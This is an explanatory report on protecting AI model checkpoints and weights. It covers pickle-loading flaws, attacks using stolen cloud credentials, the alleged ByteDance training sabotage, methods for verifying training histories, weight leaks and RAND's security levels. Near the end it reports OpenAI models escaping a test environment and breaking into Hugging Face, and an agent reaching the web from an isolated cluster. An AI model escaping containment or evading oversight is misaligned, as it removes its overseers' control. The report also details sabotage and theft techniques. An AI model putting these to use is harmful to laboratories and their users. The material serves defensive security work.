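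Before PyTorch 2.6, users had to turn on the restricted mode, `weights_only`, themselves. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw, discovered by Ji'an Zhou, that let a file run code even with the mode on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and version 2.6.0 as the fix. According to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package, versions [,2.6.0)* (2025), a malicious file could make PyTorch fall back on an older loading routine. PyTorch's manual had described the restricted mode as secure, so people who had followed its advice were exposed.

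Version 2.6 had a different flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026). A malicious checkpoint loaded in restricted mode could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the restricted loader had not properly checked some instructions or the description of the stored data. An approved list of functions does not protect against this kind of error, because the fault is in the program that reads the file.

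PyTorch fixed the second flaw in version 2.10.0, and the public record appeared in January 2026. Fixes can take much longer to reach users who get PyTorch through another supplier. Debian packages PyTorch for its version of Linux, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed two of those packages as vulnerable in June 2026. One was version 2.6.0, which already used the restricted mode by default.

Other software can also undo PyTorch's protection. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) reports that PyTorch Lightning 2.6.0 and earlier loaded checkpoints without requesting the restricted mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-58659 Detail* describes a later flaw that affected versions up to 2.6.5 even when the user requested that mode. PyTorch correctly treated the name of a piece of code in the checkpoint's settings as harmless text, but Lightning then used the name to fetch and run that code.

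Users can weaken the restricted mode themselves. If a checkpoint contains a type that PyTorch does not recognise, loading stops, and NVIDIA's manual shows how to add the type to the approved list. The manual's example is a harmless container for program settings, but an engineer trying to restart an expensive run may approve whatever type appears in the error message. Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.fabric.plugins.io.torch_io* recommends the restricted mode for files from untrusted sources, and engineers may not think of their own checkpoint bucket as untrusted.

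Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, checks pickle files for programs that still have to load them. The company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that one command at the start of a Python program makes Fickling check each pickle file's imports against an approved list. The check applies to pickle throughout the program, so it should also cover files that PyTorch reads outside its restricted mode, such as the index in version 2.7. Users can add exceptions to Fickling's list, so it too depends on their judgement.

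### What IBM's testers reached with stolen credentials

*Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins, describes attacks on systems for training and storing models. Hawkins's team at IBM, X-Force Red, carried out these attacks to test clients' security. Each attack starts with credentials that the attacker has already obtained, for example from a public code repository or by tricking an employee. The attacks therefore show how much damage stolen credentials can do, but not how often attackers manage to steal them.

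The table gives four of the results. Azure ML is Microsoft's equivalent of Amazon's SageMaker.

| Access the attacker started with | What the attacker could reach |
|---|---|
| Read-only access to S3 and SageMaker | A complete copy of a stored model |
| Read and write access to S3, read-only access to SageMaker | Code execution on the machine that ran the altered model |
| Administrator access to SageMaker | Full control of a machine used for training work |
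| A data scientist's Azure ML account | A copy of a stored model, and code execution through an altered one |

The first two rows differ only in permission to write to S3, which let an attacker who could steal a model also take over the machine that ran it. The attacker did not need permission to change anything in SageMaker, because SageMaker automatically fetched the altered file from storage. The altered files in both the SageMaker and Azure ML attacks used pickle.

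Hawkins found that the training machines frequently held credentials that an attacker could use to reach other systems, such as company data stores and the servers where teams keep records of their models. In another attack, a data scientist's notebook (a document that mixes code with notes) contained a readable password for one of those servers, and this was enough to download the models registered there.

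### Limiting write access and checking files before loading

Most people and programs that use a checkpoint only need to read it, including programs that test the model or convert the files for publication. If these programs have read-only credentials, an attacker who takes one over cannot plant code in the checkpoint, but can still copy the weights.

The training job has to write new checkpoints and read old ones. A company can let it add files but not replace them, and have a separate program delete old checkpoints. An attacker who compromised the training job could still add a malicious checkpoint, which the job would load at the next restart if the software picked the newest one.

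A short expiry time limits how long a leaked link is useful. Microsoft recommends an hour or less for every SAS link, with programs requesting new links as they need them. Wiz suggests a type of token that Azure limits to seven days and ties to a named user. Neither suits a public download page, where the link has to work for months or years. For public downloads, Wiz recommends a separate storage account that contains only the files meant for outsiders. If Microsoft had used one, the link could not have exposed the computer backups, but because it granted full control, it would still have let strangers replace the models.

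Even a link that expires after an hour may give an attacker with write access enough time to replace a model, since Unit 42 did so in less than two seconds. The expiry date matters more for theft, because copying terabytes takes time.

Versioned storage lets engineers restore an overwritten file, but a training job that loads the newest version will still load the attacker's. To prevent that, the job would have to request the exact version it saved, using a version number kept outside the bucket. Restoring the file also does not undo anything the malicious code has already done.

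Pickle files have to be checked before they are loaded. Trail of Bits quotes a Python warning that suggests using HMAC, which computes a short code from a file and a secret key. Unlike a plain hash, this code can be stored safely beside the checkpoint, because someone with write access to the bucket but not the key cannot produce a matching code for an altered file.

HMAC suits checkpoints because the same job writes and reads them, so only that job needs the key. An attacker already running code inside the job, or an employee with access to its machines, could read the key and create a valid HMAC for any file.

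## ByteDance's sabotaged training project and the checking of checkpoint histories

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, whom it accused of sabotaging a research project's training runs. Tian's work already gave him access to the training machines, so he would not have needed stolen credentials or a leaked link to interfere with the runs. ByteDance, Tian and several of his former colleagues give very different accounts of what he did, and the court case is still under appeal.

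### The lawsuit and Tian's account

ByteDance first commented in October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It added that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

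ByteDance said the rumours, which involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars, were exaggerated (Chen, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*). The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, still put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance later sought US$1.1 million in court.

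On 5 November 2024 ByteDance sent its staff a disciplinary notice, which iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) quotes. The company said that Tian Keyu, the intern it fired, had tampered with the training project in June and July 2024 because he was angry about how the team allocated resources. It also reported Tian to his university and to two industry groups. A Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on 25 November. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

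Tian at first denied everything. An unnamed ByteDance insider, cited in UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, said Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

Tian made a limited admission on a podcast in 2026, after raising nearly $30 million for his own AI company. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a column on trust in AI start-ups, he said that a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team leader had achieved nothing. Tian therefore had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs. He said he used it about five times over ten days and never touched anyone else's experiments. He accepts that he broke the rules but rejects the word "poisoning".

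The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on the ruling. The payment is one sixteenth of what ByteDance claimed in damages. ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Huxiu. The finding of breach of contract doesn't show which account is right, since Tian admits to breaking the rules.

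### What his former colleagues allege

Anonymous accounts in 2024 alleged sabotage much more serious than a few stopped jobs. Futurism quotes a commenter who wrote that malicious code had sabotaged training for several months. UDN repeats an unattributed claim that Tian wrote destructive code into a model shared by the company's staff, making training results fluctuate. If that model was a pickle file, loading it could have run the code on a colleague's machine. Neither account included evidence that outsiders could check.

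On the day the podcast appeared, five people published a longer account on GitHub under their own names. Huxiu reports that they include the first author of LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and two lead authors of Goku, a video-generation project. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the start date given in ByteDance's notice, and continued until the end of July.

The first column of the table lists changes that they allege. The other two columns are inferences from how training works.

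| Alleged change | What the team might have suspected | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the stored weights of a text encoder, which turns captions into numbers for the image model | Poor captions or a weak method | Compare the file's hash with the original's |
| Optimiser code altered to increase the error instead of reducing it | Bad data or bad settings | Repeat some steps with clean code |
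| Steps twice as large as the logs showed | Unstable training | Compare the change in the weights with the logged step size |
| Data shuffled according to the current time | A fault that nobody could reproduce | Run twice from the same checkpoint and compare the data order |
| One machine occasionally skipping synchronisation with the others | A network or hardware fault | Compare the logs of all the machines |
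| Modification dates on replaced system files set back | Nothing | Compare the files' hashes with those of a clean PyTorch installation |

On 30 July 2024 someone noticed that the PyTorch code on one machine had changed. According to the colleagues, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in, and Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day the team found the sabotage programs in his personal folder.

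Huxiu argues that stopping one person's jobs cannot explain programs that quietly spoiled training, or problems that lasted from March to July. This argument is persuasive if the files are genuine and were Tian's. But the colleagues also say that members of the group could write to one another's folders, which avoided storing terabytes of data twice. A file's presence in someone's folder is therefore weak evidence of who put it there. The login records are better evidence, but they cover only one machine.

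### Why sabotage can pass for a fault

Large training runs often break down, as Beam's did, so engineers expect faults. ByteDance's team reportedly saw the same program work on 99 machines and fail on one, then work again after a restart, which is how failing hardware behaves.

An intern's changes to PyTorch did not look suspicious in themselves. Researchers on large runs often modify library code to find faults or add features, so they need permission to do it. Huxiu also reports that ByteDance's security team was watching for outside intruders and leaked data, not for colleagues sabotaging one another's experiments. According to the colleagues, Tian also belonged to the group investigating the faults and attended its daily meetings. A saboteur in that position would know what the team planned to check next.

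Engineers usually repeat a run to tell a bug from a hardware fault. A bug tends to recur when the code, data and random numbers are the same, while a hardware fault tends to recur on the same machine. Sabotage may follow neither pattern, and may instead coincide with one person's logins or affect only certain people's jobs. Shuffling the data by the clock would have been a clever choice for a saboteur, because it made it impossible to repeat a run exactly.

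Checkpoints can help here because they contain the optimiser state. With full checkpoints from two consecutive steps, an engineer can use the learning rate and Adam's statistics in the second to calculate how far each weight should have moved. A movement twice that size would expose the doubled steps, whatever the logs showed. Most teams save only every few hundred steps, so they would have to repeat the training between two checkpoints instead, which they could do only if they had kept checkpoints from the right period.

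The repeat run needs a separate, clean copy of the software. If both runs used the same altered version of PyTorch, the second could reproduce the sabotage and the results would match.

### Linking checkpoints with hashes

Before relying on old checkpoints, investigators need to know that nobody has replaced or reordered them. A hash chain provides this. Each time the software saves a checkpoint, it writes a record and computes

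record hash = hash(previous record hash, checkpoint hash, hash of the data and settings)

If an attacker replaces the fortieth checkpoint in a series of a hundred, the checkpoint's hash no longer matches its record. Correcting that record changes the record's own hash, so the attacker also has to rewrite all sixty later records. The team will still notice if it has kept a copy of the latest record hash somewhere the attacker cannot write to.

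To build a hash chain, the software only has to read each file once and store a few dozen extra bytes. But like any hash check, the chain cannot detect damage done before a file was hashed, so a sabotaged optimiser would have produced a valid chain of bad checkpoints. To detect this sabotage, someone has to check whether the recorded training could have turned each checkpoint into the next.

### Retraining segments and testing what the model has memorised

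*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that an outside auditor can use to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer gives the auditor the data in the order it was used, the code, a series of checkpoints and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices. A company could also use these tests on its own training runs.

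The most direct test is to take one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results. Small rounding differences in the hardware mean that even two honest runs do not match exactly. The auditor therefore calculates

difference = distance between the repeated and saved checkpoints ÷ average distance the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint

and accepts a result below a limit based on the variation between honest runs.

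Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor has to choose which intervals between checkpoints to repeat. Repeating 19 of the roughly 1,890 intervals in Beam's pretraining, or 1%, would take the whole cluster about four hours. If sabotage had affected a tenth of the intervals, 19 chosen at random would have an 86% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁹). If it had affected only one interval, the chance would be 1%.

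Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test. A language model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on similar text that it has never seen. They measure this as

memorisation of a passage = average error on unseen text − error on that passage

On average, a model's memorisation of a passage peaks in the checkpoint saved just after it trained on that passage, then slowly fades. The auditor can sample 1% of the passages from each segment and check whether memorisation of them peaks in the checkpoint saved just after that segment. This requires running the model but not training it. The Choi team estimates that their new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

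They tried these tests on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. The training run lasted 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000.

In the data-addition experiment, the researchers secretly added data to one training segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because an auditor can test only the passages listed in the record. But the weights had moved unusually far during that segment. When the researchers reran the segment on the declared data alone, the result differed from the saved checkpoint by more than honest repeats differ from one another.

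The interpolation experiment tested a forged history. The researchers trained normally up to the fifth checkpoint, then made up the later ones by blending it with a final model:

forged checkpoint = *a* × final weights + (1 − *a*) × fifth checkpoint

As *a* rises gradually from 0 to 1, the weights change without a suspicious jump. The researchers could also choose the blends so that the model's error on unseen text fell as it would in a genuine run. The memorisation test still detected the forgery using 1% of the data, because the blended models had never trained on the passages assigned to them.

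They also simulated a developer who skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment, and a version of the memorisation test consistently distinguished these cases from honest training. Detecting skipped data matters because someone who adds secret data may remove an equal amount of declared data so that the weights don't move unusually far.

The two methods would probably catch different changes among those alleged at ByteDance. An optimiser that increased the error would make the model worse at passages it had just seen, so the memorisation peak should disappear. Doubling the step size might leave the peak in place, but retraining with clean code would give different weights.

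Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small changes to the weights, and that either could be enough to insert a backdoor. Memorisation also seems weaker near the end of training, when the steps get smaller, although it is stronger in larger models.

The auditor needs hardware that can repeat part of the run, and must be trusted with the weights, data and code, which creates another place where they could be stolen. The method also relies on fixing the data order in advance, using a seed computed from the whole dataset. It therefore can't check reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become the training data, so Beam's later training would need some other check.

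### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that creates its evidence while training is still going on. It records every step and repeats about 1% of them straight away:

1. Before a step, the system records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data.
2. The training program carries out the step, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
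3. The system uses the record so far to generate a random number, which decides whether to check the step. The trainer has already committed to a result by then, so it cannot cheat only on unchecked steps.
4. For a selected step, the system restores the starting state, repeats the calculation with a sealed copy of the training function and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one by hash and replaces the signing key. Someone who steals the new key cannot use it to forge earlier records.

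When the developer saves a checkpoint, the system records a hash of the whole checkpoint and the values of some randomly chosen weights. A verifier can later use these records to confirm that a checkpoint belongs to the run.

Computing a full cryptographic hash of every weight at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hash the much smaller result. Changing one weight changes this hash. To keep the hash the same, an attacker has to change more weights in each row they alter than the random matrix has columns. Such a broad change is more likely to show up when the system compares individual weights.

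The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2.02 billion parameters, on two GPUs, it made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The same slowdown would add nearly four days to Beam's 20.2-day pretraining run. Beam is about 250 times larger than the largest model tested, so the actual slowdown could be quite different.

The system detected random corruption of the weights almost every time. It also detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In a harder test, the researchers tried to train a model to behave differently without changing its fingerprint. The fingerprint check exposed every altered model they reported.

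The detection rate depends heavily on how many steps the attacker alters. If the system checks 1% of steps, the chance that *k* altered steps all escape is about 0.99 to the power of *k*:

- 1 altered step escapes 99% of the time;
- 100 altered steps escape 37% of the time;
- 300 altered steps escape 5% of the time.

Under Liu and Sharma's formula, a cheat who alters one or two steps will usually get past the checks the first time. They write that a cheat would need about 100 full training runs, on average, but that is true only for someone who alters around 460 steps.

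Changing the weights between steps is much riskier for the attacker than briefly changing the training code. The fingerprint at the start of each step has to match the one from the end of the previous step, and the verifier compares every pair, not just 1% of them.

The design also has to trust some of the software on the training machine. Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker has full user-level control of the training program, its memory and its storage, but cannot forge or modify the small, disguised program that signs the records. They call their protection for the Python code that this program shares with the trainer "best-effort". Former colleagues at ByteDance allege that Tian used administrator rights to replace system files, which would go beyond what the design assumes. Liu and Sharma describe a stronger version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the disguised program, but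 they chose the program for speed.

If someone alters the optimiser before the run starts, the system may seal the altered version as the official training function. Each step the verifier repeats would then match the recorded result. The verifier can prevent this by getting the function's expected hash from a clean machine.

Restarts could also cause problems, because the security proof counts an abandoned run as a failure. This rule prevents a cheat from retrying until the random checks miss the cheating. A run that restarted as often as Beam's would need a way to continue the record after a crash without allowing such retries.

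### Encrypted checkpoints that block substitution

Checking the history may reveal a bad checkpoint only after the job has loaded it and trained for days. Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, designed encrypted checkpoints that also prevent a job from loading the wrong one.

Encryption keeps a thief from reading the weights, but on its own it doesn't stop an attacker from replacing the latest checkpoint with an older one from the same run. The older checkpoint would decrypt normally, and the job would lose the training done since. Authenticated encryption can prevent this by adding a check code, similar to an HMAC, that covers both the encrypted data and a label such as the run's name and step number. If the job is set to load the checkpoint from step 5,000 and is given the one from step 3,000, the code does not match and loading fails.

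The job has to get the right label from somewhere the attacker cannot change. The company also needs hardware or software that keeps the key from its own staff, and if it loses the key, it loses the checkpoints. Encryption doesn't protect against deletion of the files or sabotage inside the training program, because the system encrypts damaged weights too.

### When the history is valid but the data are bad

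A model trained correctly on bad data will pass all these checks. If an insider adds poisoned documents to the dataset before the run begins, the hashes will match, retraining will reproduce the checkpoints, and the memorisation test will confirm that the model learned from those documents.

The noise allegedly added to a text encoder at ByteDance would have caused a similar problem if someone had added it before the record started. The declared starting point would have included the damaged encoder, and the team would have had to compare the encoder with a trusted original to find the noise.

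A good record is still useful when someone discovers bad data later. Liu and Sharma's system stores hashes of short sequences from every batch, so an investigator who has found a poisoned document can look up whether the run used it and at which steps. The team would then know which checkpoints were saved before the run first used it.

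## Meta's LLaMA leak and the protection of unreleased weights

Hashes and training records can reveal that a checkpoint was altered but not that it was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked to the public about a week after Meta began offering them to researchers.

### How LLaMA became public

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 GB at 16 bits each. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

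On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. A torrent lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server, so the files can stay available after the first uploader leaves. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

Meta confirmed the leak indirectly. It did not deny it when the magazine Vice asked, and it defended sharing models with researchers. In its statement to CyberScoop, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process. Meta did not say who had leaked the weights.

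In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved and what technical safeguards it had used. Meta chose which researchers to give the files to, but then had to rely on each of them not to share the files.

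### The Mistral leak of January 2024

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in a similar way. In January 2024, Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the file's origin in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, blaming the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a quantised copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The model still equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users, according to The Decoder.

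Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the company may be able to tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had helped find the employee. A watermark may discourage leaks, but it does not stop anyone from running or copying the model.

Mistral did not demand that the uploader take the model down. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's repository, users asked Mensch to release the 16-bit version. They had only GGUF files with rounded weights, and converting those weights back to 16-bit numbers cannot recover the precision lost in rounding.

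A customer's employee leaked Mistral's weights, and someone Meta had approved for access probably leaked LLaMA's. Both companies had given their weights to outsiders, so stronger defences around their own servers would not have prevented the leaks.

### Why nobody can recall leaked weights

A company cannot disable leaked weights the way a user can disable a leaked password by changing it, because the weights run without contacting the company that trained them. The company can train a replacement, but the leaked model will still work as well as before.

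A company can ask websites to remove a leaked model, which makes it harder to find. But anyone who has already downloaded the model still has a copy and can upload it again. Blumenthal and Hawley noted that a company can update a model it runs centrally when it discovers abuse, while LLaMA would always be available to people who wanted to misuse it.

A leaked model loses value as newer ones overtake it. Mensch could be relaxed about the leak of an old model based on weights that Meta had already released, but a laboratory whose best unreleased model leaked would have much more to fear.

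### What a thief gains from each kind of file

A thief needs only the final weights to run the model without the creator's restrictions or monitoring. Training may have taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further to weaken those refusals.

The extra files in a full checkpoint are useful mainly to a rival developer, which could study how the run was set up or continue it. The rival would also need the training code, the same data and a large cluster to continue the run exactly.

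A checkpoint saved before safety training has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. LLaMA was such a model, trained only to continue text. Blumenthal and Hawley gave the example of asking for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and needs money. ChatGPT refused the request, but LLaMA wrote the note.

Early checkpoints usually have weaker abilities, though. One from the end of Beam's pretraining would lack what the model learned in midtraining and reinforcement learning. The most dangerous checkpoint to lose would be one saved after a model had gained most of its skills but before it learned to refuse harmful requests. It could remain in a storage bucket long after the developer had released a safer model, so it needs at least as much protection as the final weights.

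### How long it takes to copy a model

The Beam model has 501 billion parameters, so its 16-bit weights take up about 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. Compressing each weight to 4 bits cuts the size and transfer time to a quarter. The table also shows Beam's full pretraining checkpoint.

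| Connection speed | 4-bit weights (0.25 TB) | 16-bit weights (1 TB) | Full checkpoint (7.7 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours | 17 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 5.6 hours | 22 hours | 7 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 9.3 days | 71 days |

These times apply if the thief can use the connection's full bandwidth and nothing interrupts the transfer. Laboratories limit outgoing traffic to make such transfers slower. A cap of 10 Mbit/s would give a security team days to notice a theft that might otherwise finish overnight.

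A thief can get around a cap on outgoing data by sending small amounts over several weeks. Compressing the weights first would save time, but it requires running a program on the laboratory's machines, which creates another chance of detection. If the laboratory has already made a 4-bit version for its own use, the thief can take that instead. A cap also does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

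Caps are easier to apply to training machines than to servers that answer customers. If a popular service produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token, the answers alone would need 32 Mbit/s. At that rate, a thief could send out the 4-bit weights in about 17 hours. The service could spread its traffic over many machines with a low cap on each, but a thief who controlled several of them could send a different part of the model from each one.

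### RAND's attack routes and security levels

The most detailed public plan for preventing such thefts comes from Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw;
- using stolen or guessed credentials;
- undermining the system that controls access;
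- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacking features specific to AI, such as the interface through which users query the model;
- reaching isolated data or networks by unusual technical means;
- gaining physical access to the machines;
- compromising a supplier's hardware or software;
- bribing, threatening or planting an employee.

The report estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed by each route. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. The resources in the table are upper limits for one operation.

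| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
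| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights. They also call for programmes against insider threats, several independent layers of defence, and tests by outside experts who imitate real attackers. By these standards, sending the whole model to outside researchers or customers, as Meta and Mistral did, is suitable only if the company could accept the weights leaking.

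Some defences against states did not yet exist in a practical form. These included hardware that holds the weights and returns only the model's answers, physical limits on how much data can leave a building, and completely isolated networks for training. Nevo and colleagues expected these to take years to develop and urged laboratories to start at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

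OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, commits the company to several of these measures. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them and uses multi-party approval. It runs models in isolated environments that block outgoing connections by default. It also screens and trains its staff and watches for unusual activity.

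Multi-party approval means that no employee can open the weights alone. One person requests access, at least one other approves it, and the system records both decisions. A thief who steals one employee's credentials would still need a second person's approval. The approval rule does not protect weights already in the memory of a running server, because that server has permission to use them.

Confidential computing addresses that weakness. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the processor, where even the machine's administrator should not be able to read them. A key service sends the decryption key only if a signed report from the chip shows that it is running the approved software. The method fails if that software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if an insider can get a malicious version approved.

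In 2024 OpenAI proposed extending this protection to GPUs as one of six improvements to the security of AI data centres. The security measures listed in its governance framework include encryption in storage and in transit but not during use. OpenAI describes the list as incomplete, so it may use confidential computing without saying so.

Anthropic ties its protection of weights to what each model can do. As the company explained when it revised its policy in February 2026, the policy calls for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passes certain thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make dangerous weapons. Anthropic put one such set, called ASL-3, into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It included two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on the rate of outgoing traffic.

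Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. This corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3.

Outsiders can verify little of this. OpenAI's framework cites independent audits, including ones against SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. Such audits check whether a company has the controls it describes and follows them. They do not show which of RAND's five kinds of attacker the company could stop.

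### Cutting training machines off from the internet

OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 because some of its own models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network connections and removed shared services that might have flaws. It also cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

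These measures were not enough. In late September OpenAI found that an AI agent in training had reached the web from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurements, logs and logins. AI agents that it set to attack these services found flaws in almost every one.

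OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed it in October without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that network barriers now isolate the entire cluster. The company regularly has its strongest models try to escape it.

The barriers were meant to contain the models, but they also make theft harder. An intruder on a training machine could have sent weights out through the flawed services that OpenAI's agents found. Isolation does not protect every copy, because a developer has to move the finished weights to other servers before customers can use the model, and each move creates another place where someone could steal them.

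### Two models break into a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result relevant to these defences. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help.

The network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for ordinary office work, administration and research, each with its own accounts. AISI did not plant a way in. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account, which would give them control of that system's Windows machines.

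Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

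Progress had been fast. AISI reported that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier test, which used a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded.
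- A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they had no login details.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

The test does not show that the models could steal weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it did not require them to find weights, get a second person's approval or send out a terabyte unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

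Still, $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigned to amateurs in 2024. In setting its levels, RAND assumed that a more capable attack needs more skilled people and more money. If a model can supply the skill, a laboratory that relied on that assumption when choosing its defences may now be protected only against weaker attackers than it expected.

For now, amateurs cannot easily use these models without safeguards. Haigh expects openly released models to reach similar ability during 2027, after which anyone with enough computing power could run one without OpenAI's restrictions. Someone who stole the Astra weights would not have to wait, and could use the stolen model to attack other laboratories.

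### Theft and distillation

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a theft leaves the original in place, and a laboratory that misses the transfer may never find out. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to use it quietly, unlike the people who posted LLaMA and Miqu on 4chan.

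Reports of companies "copying" a model often refer to distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The developer needs only ordinary customer access and never obtains the weights. The new model has different weights and may match the original on some tasks but fall short on others. Encrypting weights or requiring two people's approval does not prevent distillation. The defences against it are limits on each customer's usage and checks for suspicious patterns of questions.

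### Does strict protection slow research?

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new, tighter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other jobs waited until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring the models added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

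Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might find a model's faults. Blumenthal and Hawley criticized Meta but accepted that access to a full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not. Researchers studying how a model works internally need to measure what happens inside it, which they cannot do by reading its answers.

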